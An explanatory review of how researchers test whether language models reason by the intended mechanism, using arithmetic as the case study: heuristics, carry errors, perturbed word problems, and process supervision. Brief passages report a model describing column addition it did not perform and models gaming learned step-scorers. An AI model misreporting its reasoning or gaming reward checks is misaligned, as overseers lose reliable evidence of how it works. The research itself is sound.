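# Training a student model to reason for the right reasons, and verifying that it does

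## Right answers and right mechanisms

Engineers train a neural network, here called the student model, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the answers they want. The student can give correct answers on the training examples without using the intended algorithm, which is the procedure its trainers have in mind. The computation that actually produces its answers is called its mechanism. Researchers who want models to be "right for the right reasons" ask whether training can also determine the mechanism, and what evidence would show that it had.

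Different networks could get 27 + 64 = 91 by different mechanisms. One could look the answer up in a table with an entry for each of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Another could combine two heuristics, which are rules that narrow down or guess the answer on some inputs without carrying out the full procedure. One rule places the sum between 88 and 97, and the other gives its last digit as 1. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 1, so only 91 fits both rules. A third network could do column addition as children learn it. It adds 7 and 4 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 2 + 6 + 1 to get 9.

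All three mechanisms give 91, but their results can differ on longer numbers. The table has no entry for 4,327 + 2,864. The last-digit rule still works, but the estimate has to be much more precise relative to the size of the sum. If it narrows the sum to the hundred numbers from 7,150 to 7,249, ten of those still end in 1. Column addition repeats the same step in two more columns and gives 7,191.

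Changing values inside the network during the calculation also distinguishes these mechanisms. If the network is adding 27 and 64 by column addition, changing the carry from 1 to 0 makes it answer 81. The table and the two rules have no carry to change. But lowering the two rules' size estimate by ten also gives 81, so a better test copies in a value from a different problem. For example, 21 + 64 = 85 involves no carry. Copying in the carry from 15 + 18 makes column addition give 95, while copying in the size estimate from 15 + 18, which is somewhere in the thirties, makes the two rules give 35.

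*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of ordinary language models doing arithmetic, found mostly a large collection of heuristics.

### What people mean by "the right reasons"

Human students can also reach right answers by wrong methods. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old who was making better than average progress through a self-paced course and whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils. Interviews showed that he was passing the course's tests with rules for fractions and decimals that he had made up. Graders don't reliably catch this. In *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (2011),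 over 77% of 202 scientists and educators gave full credit to a student's bare statement that 16/64 = 1/4. A student can get that answer by striking out the two 6s, but the same method turns 12/24, which is 1/2, into 1/4.

In machine learning, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines the phrase in its title. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge". One demonstration used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit during training but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, while the same kind of network scored 98% and 96% without the squares.

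Their remedy was to add a penalty to training. A person marks the parts of each input that ought not to matter, setting $A_{nd} = 1$ where feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant, and training then minimises

$$\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\hat y$ the network's predicted probabilities and $\theta$ its weights. The first sum falls as the answers improve. The second grows when a small change to an irrelevant feature would change the output, and the last term keeps the weights small. When trained with the second sum included, the network learned to ignore the squares.

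"The right reasons" here means the right features of the input. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied nearly the same idea to language. They studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another, and suspected that the models were only checking whether the second sentence reused words from the first. That check correctly accepts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly accepts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing. They built a test set called HANS from cases where such shortcuts fail. Four models that had done well on the standard test, including BERT, then among the best available, mostly scored below 10% on those cases, where guessing would give 50%.

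Choosing the right features is not enough for addition. The table, the pair of rules and column addition all depend on all four digits of 27 and 64, so no digit can be marked as irrelevant, and a penalty like the one above cannot separate the three methods.

Other researchers use "right reasons" to mean that the steps a model writes before its answer, its chain of thought, are valid. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed written reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three small language models, counting reasoning as flawed if its quality score fell below a cut-off.

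The most demanding reading requires the network itself to run the intended algorithm, which valid written steps do not establish. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. It had used the right features and its written steps were valid, but it had computed the sum by a different mechanism from the one it described.

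### A function and the algorithms that compute it

Addition is a function, meaning a pairing of inputs with outputs, and many algorithms, or procedures, can compute it. Cognitive scientists, following Zenon Pylyshyn, call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they agree in their inputs and outputs and "strongly equivalent" if they run the same program. They have faced their own version of the verification problem for decades, since they can't read a person's program directly either. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the usual evidence, such as response times and people's own reports, cannot decide between rival models of a mental computation unless the states in those models correspond to states of the brain. On that view, researchers have to study the procedure and the brain together.

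*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same program". One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. A modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller, while an older one keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 21 and 6, the modern version goes to 6 and 3 and stops. The older one reduces the 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, and then reduces the 6 to 3 as well. These look like different algorithms, but a simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes would most naturally divide by repeated subtraction, which makes the two versions identical on that machine.

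So whether a student runs the intended algorithm has no answer until someone fixes the level of detail. In practice trainers can do this by listing the intermediate values they care about and what each should depend on. For column addition, write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the digits in column $i$, counting from the right and starting at 0, and $c_i$ for the carry coming into that column, with $c_0 = 0$. The digit to write down and the carry to pass on are

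$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A network that computes each $c_i$ in this way and uses it to get $s_i$ does column addition in the sense that matters here, however it stores the digits. (Even with the values fixed, more than one algorithm can sometimes fit the same evidence.)

### Why training on answers doesn't choose a mechanism

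Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. If the loss depends only on answers, two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Which one training finds depends on everything else about the run, such as the network's design, its starting weights and any bias towards small weights.

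Two-digit training data cannot rule out a simpler version of the carry rule above, which passes on a 1 if $a_i + b_i \ge 10$ and ignores the carry coming in. The two rules disagree only when a column's digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right. The units column receives no carry, so the simpler rule always gets the carry into the tens right. If the last column writes down its whole total, every two-digit sum is correct. On 157 + 248, however, the simpler rule gives 305 instead of 405, because 5 + 4 reaches 10 only with the carry from the units. With random three-digit numbers, this happens in 4.5% of cases (a 10% chance that the tens digits add up to 9, times a 45% chance that the units carry). A trainer who sees 95.5% accuracy might well attribute the remaining errors to noise.

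Ross and colleagues trained a network on small coloured images that two unrelated rules classified equally well, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule on every restart. When they penalised attention to the corners, the same network learned the top-row rule instead. It could learn either rule, so accuracy does not explain why ordinary training kept arriving at the corner rule.

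Natural data usually contain some examples that contradict the shortcut, but these may be too few to stop a model from learning it. In the data that McCoy and colleagues examined, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the first sentence had a "not" or similar word and the second had none, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation and keep the word-overlap one. Adding HANS-style examples to the training set made the failures less severe, but this requires someone to have thought of the shortcut beforehand.

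A shop till that only ever adds two-digit prices can work perfectly well from a complete table of sums, because its conditions of use never change. The mechanism matters when a network meets inputs unlike its training data, or when people act on the rule it has learned. Ross and colleagues cite a model designed to help prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission to hospital. This was true of the records, because patients with asthma had received better care from the start. Using this rule to decide who gets that care would have directed it away from the patients in most danger.

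### Transformers, students and teachers

Most networks in this field are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single digits or whole numbers. In Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, because every number up to 1,000 has its own token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

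The network alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each contains several attention heads that do this separately. For example, one head might copy the 68 to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers work on one position at a time, combining the information that has arrived there. At the last position, the network produces a probability for every possible next token, then appends one token to the text and runs again. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. If the network computes a carry, the carry must appear in the activations or in text the model has already written.

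A student model can learn from correct answers, from worked steps or from a description of the algorithm. It can also learn from another network. In distillation, trainers take an already trained network, usually a larger one, as the teacher model and train the student to match it. The standard method, as Wu, Lubana and colleagues set it out in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, compares the two networks' output probabilities $p_t$ and $p_s$ on each input $x$ and minimises the average of

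$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{p_s(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero exactly when the probabilities agree. This gives the student more to go on than bare answers do. A teacher that puts 95% on 91 and most of the remainder on 81 is giving away something about how it goes wrong. But the comparison still covers only outputs, and only on the inputs that the trainers chose. Wu and colleagues point out that a student can in principle match its teacher through a different mechanism. (They use "mechanism" for the set of input features that a model's output depends on, which is closer to the sense in Ross and colleagues than to an algorithm running inside.)

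### Why arithmetic

Arithmetic suits these questions because people already know what the right mechanism would look like inside the model. A few lines of code can compute every carry in a sum, so researchers can look for those values in the activations, or change one and predict what the answer should become. One experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes half-finished written working for four-digit sums and changes only the carry into the next column. It would be hard to make such an isolated change to an argument about history.

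There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so memorized answers can cover almost none of them. A researcher can always generate new problems, including as many of the rare, awkward cases as a test requires.

There are also several known algorithms to tell apart. Column addition works from the right, but a language model writes its answer from the left, so it must produce the leading digit before column addition would have reached it. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by teaching a left-to-right method called GASING, which builds the answer from the largest place value down. Adding from the left generally means revising earlier digits. For example, 2 + 6 gives a provisional 8, which becomes 9 when the next column sums to 11 and carries a 1. The mechanism a model learns is also not predetermined. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*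 (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication does build an explicit internal carry if a space comes before each digit of the answer. The paper attributes the contrast with large language models to training data that never forced them to carry systematically.

Arithmetic may be too easy a test case. The intermediate values in an addition problem, such as the carries, are known in advance, but most tasks people give to language models, such as medical diagnosis, have no agreed procedure to compare a mechanism with. A verification method that fails on addition is unlikely to work on those tasks, but success on addition may depend on knowing every intermediate value in advance.

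Even within arithmetic, results depend on how a model splits up its numbers. Column addition as people do it needs separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not hold for models that read one digit at a time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, as Bie, Dick and colleagues explain in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). It receives 4,327 as 432 and 7, and 12,864 as 128 and 64. The 432 counts tens and the 128 counts hundreds, so the model has to work out the place values before it can add the columns.

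## Tests on answers: new problems, longer numbers and patterns of error

A test on answers can separate two mechanisms only on problems where they give different answers. Column addition and the simplified carry rule, which ignores the carry coming in, give the same answers to two-digit sums, so even a million of those would not distinguish them, but they give different answers to 157 + 248. Testing a student model from the outside therefore mostly means choosing problems, then working out what else could have caused the wrong answers.

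### New problems and longer numbers

The simplest test is to hold some problems back from training and check whether the student can solve them. A student that had only memorized its training answers would fail.

Outsiders rarely know which problems a company kept out of a public language model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a standard test set. The model correctly completed more than half of the questions, which suggests that they were in its training data. Testing on newly generated problems avoids this. *MatheMagic* (2025) builds its arithmetic tests from a random seed, so anyone can reproduce a test exactly or make a new one by changing the seed.

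Fresh problems can still be too much like the training problems. If a student trains on random three-digit sums and the test uses more of the same, the simplified carry rule scores 95.5% on both. Longer numbers are a stricter test, because column addition still works on them and narrower methods tend to fail. Researchers call success on them length generalisation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, describes failure to generalise to longer numbers as a robust pattern across tasks and network designs. But *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports transformers that handle both longer numbers and more numbers at once than they trained on.

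Passing a test on longer numbers is more informative than failing one. A student that fails on ten-digit sums may have learned the carry rule perfectly but still fail to line up the digits in the right columns, because it never saw those positions in training. Some procedures also take many more steps as numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that language models could add large numbers, but every model it tested failed to multiply 15-digit ones. Long multiplication of two 15-digit numbers requires 225 single-digit products, so even a model that has learned the right procedure has many chances to make a mistake.

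### Balancing the carries

Few random sums distinguish a good carry rule from a bad one, so researchers build test sets with more of the sums that do. If half the problems in a three-digit test have tens digits that add up to 9 and a carry from the units, the simplified rule scores 50% instead of the 95.5% it scores on random sums.

Whether the simplified rule gets a sum right depends more on how far each carry travels than on the number of carries. Both 999 + 999 and 555 + 445 carry in all three columns. In 999 + 999, the digits in every column add up to more than 10 on their own, so the rule gives the right answer. In 555 + 445, the tens and hundreds reach 10 only because of the carry from the right, so the rule gives 900 instead of 1,000. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) therefore sorts problems by how many columns a carry passes through.

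*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small networks to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000 and selected those that scored above 97% on random problems. It then supplemented this ordinary test with unusual sets, including one of sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The networks remained generally accurate, but accuracy fell as they had more numbers to add, especially on the hard-carry problems. This is reassuring about two-number addition, although the hard-carry set includes 999 + 999, which the simplified rule would also get right.

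### Word problems with the numbers changed

To solve a word problem, a model has to decide which calculations to do and then do them. A common test changes the numbers but keeps the story the same. A model that solves the original by a general method should do about as well with the new numbers, while one that remembers the original should do worse.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models and found lower accuracy on the new versions. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names. They took this as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

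*ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short program for each question, and running the program on five new sets of numbers gave the new answers. GPT-4o's accuracy with written working fell from 93.7% to 75.7% on GSM8K questions and from 84.3% to 50.8% on questions from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. But three people checked 100 cases from each set and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, so faulty answer keys could explain up to about half of each drop.

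Later work suggests that the drops are smaller and have more varied causes. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models from GSM-Symbolic. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8. The drop for Microsoft's phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that weak arithmetic was more to blame than reliance on memorized word problems.

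To address the faulty answer keys, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, kept a rewritten problem only if Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted a proof of its answer. By their standard, three earlier rewriting methods had supplied correct answers for only 80–87% of MATH problems. Some models still did worse on the checked problems. The small model Qwen2-1.5B, for example, lost 21.1 percentage points on the easiest ones. Other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer.

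A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, shows hardly any drop. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested it on 1,000 pairs of problems and found 97.9% accuracy on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. A model using a general method would be expected to score about the same on both, but the altered versions had been public since 2024, so Haiku 4.5 may have trained on them too.

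Even a genuine drop in accuracy does not show that a model kept using its old method. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared written solutions to original, lightly altered and heavily altered problems. Six models did worse on the heavily altered problems, but their solutions had also moved further from the heuristics they used on the originals. A model can also calculate correctly when it should not calculate at all. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gave the GSM-Symbolic questions impossible premises, and all four models tended to compute an answer without flagging the problem. A program that did column addition perfectly would do the same, so this result is evidence about how the models choose what to calculate, not about how they add.

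### What the errors look like

Different mechanisms can produce the same correct answers, but they tend to make different errors. Asking the same questions repeatedly can reveal the difference. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set right. If it follows a fixed rule that is wrong for the other 40%, it will miss the same problems every time. If it makes errors at random, with a 40% chance on each problem, it will fail all of five attempts on only about 1% of problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

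Bie and colleagues examined the errors models make in addition. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B and three versions of Gemini 2.5 to add two random numbers and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Accuracy fell significantly below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

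Most of the errors are of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10. For example, a model that answers 20 to 11 + 19 has omitted the carry from the units column, which totals 10.

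Together these explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Of the roughly 18,000 errors across all the models that fitted at least one description, 52% were only close carry errors, 45% were only misalignments, and 3% were both. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. The misalignments seem related to how models split up digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to read digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, most often shifted it by one.

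The close carry errors show that the simplified carry rule is not a full explanation. That rule can only miss a carry, which makes the next digit too low, but the models also produced digits that were too high.

What the models do instead is less clear, but they might be doing column addition with occasional mistakes. If each close carry independently goes wrong with probability $p$, a model gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 74% for $p = 0.02$ and $n = 15$. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last carry.

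But a network that never passes a carry from column to column could make the same errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe a proposal by Wen and colleagues in which the network estimates each carry directly from all the digits to the right. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the two digits $j$ columns to the right of position $p$, the estimate is

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

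and rounding it down gives the carry. For the hundreds column of 157 + 248, this is 9/10 + 15/100 = 1.05, so the carry is 1. For 152 + 246 it is 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98, so the carry is 0. A little noise could push either number across 1, and this is most likely when the next column totals 9 or 10.

The two explanations imply different patterns of error. An estimate of 0.99 is easier to push over 1 than an estimate of 0.90, even though the next column totals 9 in both cases, but slips with a fixed probability $p$ would be equally common in both. Sorting close carry errors by the size of the estimate could favour one explanation over the other, but it would not rule out a mechanism that nobody had thought to compare.

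Multiplication errors follow a different pattern in the small model Qwen3.5-2B. Bolton and colleagues found that 92.7% of its wrong tens digits were still correctly even or odd, against about 44% by chance. Most of these errors cannot come from a carry that is off by one, because that would make an even digit odd or an odd digit even. The model may track whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself. Similar-sized models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this pattern.

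*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 32 of the 47 wrong answers Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave on long lists in a counting task were exactly 100 too low. It looks as if the model worked out the last digit exactly but estimated the size poorly. But a model that counted one by one and then dropped a hundred would give the same answers.

### A formula for accuracy, and a model that did not fit

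Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to predict accuracy from the length of a task. Their formula is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(s,y) = \int_0^y t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the length, such as the number of digits in each number. The value $r$ reflects the noise per token, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one. $\Gamma(s)$ is the value of $\gamma(s,y)$ when $y$ is infinite, which keeps $a$ between 0 and 1.

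The derivation compares the model with an ideal one that never errs. Small faults in attention shift the model's internal result away from the ideal one in $q$ independent directions. Each shift follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to $c$. The model answers wrongly if the total distance crosses a threshold, and the formula gives the probability that it does not. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls as tasks get longer. With the values that fit Gemini 2.5 Flash on one version of addition ($r = 0.00169$, $q = 3.5$), the formula gives almost 100% at 10 digits, 79% at 20 and 40% at 30.

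Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suggested that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to list the digits of each number, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair and deal with the carries. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

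This fits their explanation, but the new prompt changed more than the model's choice of algorithm. Listing and pairing the digits also makes misalignment much less likely, which was the main error Bie and colleagues found in the same model, though with a different prompt. A model that always used one algorithm but sometimes misaligned the digits might also have an erratic curve, and the new prompt would help with that too. The formula rests on four assumptions, and its failure does not show which of them is false.

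The fitted values are another reason for caution. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, $q$ rose from 0.24 with the plain prompt to 0.56 with the new one, while the other two models had 3.5 and 3.1. Since $q$ represents the number of competing tokens, values below 1 are hard to interpret. A good fit also does not establish a single algorithm, because Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fit about equally well with $c$ in place of $c^2$, which corresponds to a different account of how errors build up.

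The data are public, so someone could sort Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain-addition errors by type at each length. If misalignments account for the dips in accuracy, we don't need to suppose that the model switches algorithms. Until someone checks, switching is a reasonable guess, but there is at least one other good explanation.

### What a perfect score leaves open

An error pattern can rule out a mechanism that predicts different errors, but it cannot confirm a mechanism, because others may predict the same errors. A perfect score cannot confirm one either, and it leaves no errors to examine.

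A rule that passes a carry through at most three consecutive columns that sum to 9, then drops it, fails on about 1 in 4,400 random ten-digit sums. It would therefore get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 such sums about 80% of the time. A carry-balanced test with longer runs of these columns would catch it, but a similar rule could carry correctly through ten or twenty columns before failing. For any test, some rule gives the right answer to every problem in it and fails on problems outside it.

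Testing more problems would eliminate some of these rules, but it cannot distinguish between algorithms that are all correct. A network could add from the right, add from the left and revise earlier digits, or convert both numbers to binary, add them and convert back. These methods give the same answer to every problem, so even testing every possible sum could not show which one the network uses. Small networks with equal accuracy can in fact use different algorithms. Comparing a student's answers with its teacher's on altered inputs has the same limit.

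A network that solves a wide range of new addition problems is very unlikely to be using a lookup table of whole answers, since there are far too many ten-digit sums to store. Correct answers to sums with long carries are also evidence against narrow heuristics. For example, 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,444 is 9,999,999,999, and raising the last digit of either number by 1 changes every digit of the answer. A network that reliably gets such pairs of sums right must have some way for the last digits of the numbers to affect the first digit of the answer, which amounts to carrying in some form, though the test does not reveal which form.

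It also does not rule out memorisation on a smaller scale, since column addition relies on a table of 100 single-digit sums. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edited a language model's weights to suppress memorised material and found that the model got worse at arithmetic but kept seemingly related skills. In one case the model wrote the same working as before the edit but got the calculation wrong. The paper suggests that models of this size may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation depends on parts of the network with few other uses.

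The reply also works only if a network generalises widely, but none of the models that Bie and colleagues tested without code stayed reliable up to 100 digits.

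## Written working as evidence of how an answer was reached

When a model writes out its steps before answering, the steps seem to show how it reached the answer, which the answer alone cannot do. How much they reveal depends on three properties, any one of which can hold without the other two. The steps may be valid, so that each follows from the problem and the steps before it. The answer may depend on them, so that different steps would have led to a different answer. And they may describe what the network computed. Researchers use the word "faithful" for both the second and the third property, which makes their results easy to misread.

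Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and then writes out a correct column addition. The written steps are valid, but they don't describe how the model reached 95. It computed the answer before writing them, so changing them would not change the answer.

Now suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 14, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9". It got the 9 and the 5 from the same two heuristics, and it copies its answer from the digits it wrote. The working contains a false statement and describes sums the network never did. The answer still depends on the working, because if someone changes the written 9 to an 8, the model answers 85.

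A model can also describe a bad method accurately. For example, a model that uses the simplified carry rule on 157 + 248 might settle on 305 and then write that nothing carries into the hundreds because 5 + 4 is only 9. This matches what it computed, but the step is invalid because it ignores the carry from the units. Correcting the text would not change the answer, which the model had already settled on.

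### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Trainers can reward a model for its final answer (outcome supervision) or give it feedback on each step (process supervision). Only process supervision can distinguish a solution that reaches the correct answer by good steps from one that reaches it by bad steps.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. For the outcome version, they had a language model write 96 solutions to each training problem, then trained it on those that ended in the right answer. For the process version, they trained the same model to imitate solutions written by people, which supervises every step. The error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome version and 22.3% for the process version.

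The two models differed more in their working. Human raters checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model and found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome model's solutions and 11.4% of the process model's. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% counting only solutions where both raters found a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% counting those where either rater did. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

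The best system got 12.7% of answers wrong, and only 3.4% of its right answers had mistakes in the working. It combined the model trained on human solutions with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions, trained only on whether final answers were right. When Uesato and colleagues tested such a reward model, its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a network than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. They also caution that written steps need not represent the reasoning inside the network. Their error rates for working therefore measure only whether the written steps are valid.

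Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, supported process supervision with a larger experiment. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Four steps at 0.95 score 0.81, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17. When this model chose the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than with a reward model trained on final answers or by taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, and the model trained on step labels again did better.

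But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Better feedback on steps helped them choose among solutions, but they did not test whether training on that feedback would change how a student model reasons.

### Where the step labels come from now

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and much of the later work looks for a substitute. A common one, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sets out, is to stop a solution after step $t$, have a model finish it $N$ times, and score the step by how often it gets the right answer $v^*$:

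$$\hat q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = v^*],$$

where $v_i$ is the answer from the $i$-th attempt and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

This measures whether a step is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Suppose a student adding 157 and 248 writes "7 + 8 = 14, write 5, carry 1". The statement is false, but the digit and the carry are right, so most attempts will reach 405 and the step will score close to 1. A good first step on a very hard problem can score close to 0 because the attempts fail later. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that these scores take a lot of computation and may not match the step's correctness.

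They instead train a checker to reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction. A checker with 4 billion weights, trained on 3,200 solutions, became good at judging steps without training on any step labels. This fits what Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022.

Other researchers want more reliable labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from Lean, the proof checker, and uses them to train a network that judges proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned judges with checks that a program carries out, on the grounds that learned judges are opaque and a model can learn to game them. In arithmetic, such checks can cover every written carry.

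*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable, and *VeriGate* (2026) describes models exploiting quirks in the networks that score them. A perfect step checker would prevent this gaming, but it would still check only the written text. A student model could get full marks for column additions that play no part in producing its answers.

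### Changing the working to see if the answer changes

Researchers can directly test whether an answer depends on the written working by altering the steps and letting the model continue. The result is easiest to interpret when every step has exactly one correct value. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and are moved by a list of swaps. Models wrote down the full arrangement after each swap, and Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one. A model that depends on its working should give the answer that follows from the wrong arrangement.

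Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, this happened 16–18% of the time with 0.6 billion weights and 97–100% with 14 billion. Some of the difference comes from skill, because a model that loses track of the boxes cannot follow an edit correctly either. But the small models followed the edit only 39–44% of the time even when their own steps had been right up to that point.

The larger models needed their written working. When they had to answer without it, every capable model scored at chance, about 1 in 24, on problems with four or more swaps. No model got back to the true arrangement after the planted error more than 6% of the time, so heavy dependence on written steps also means that one wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

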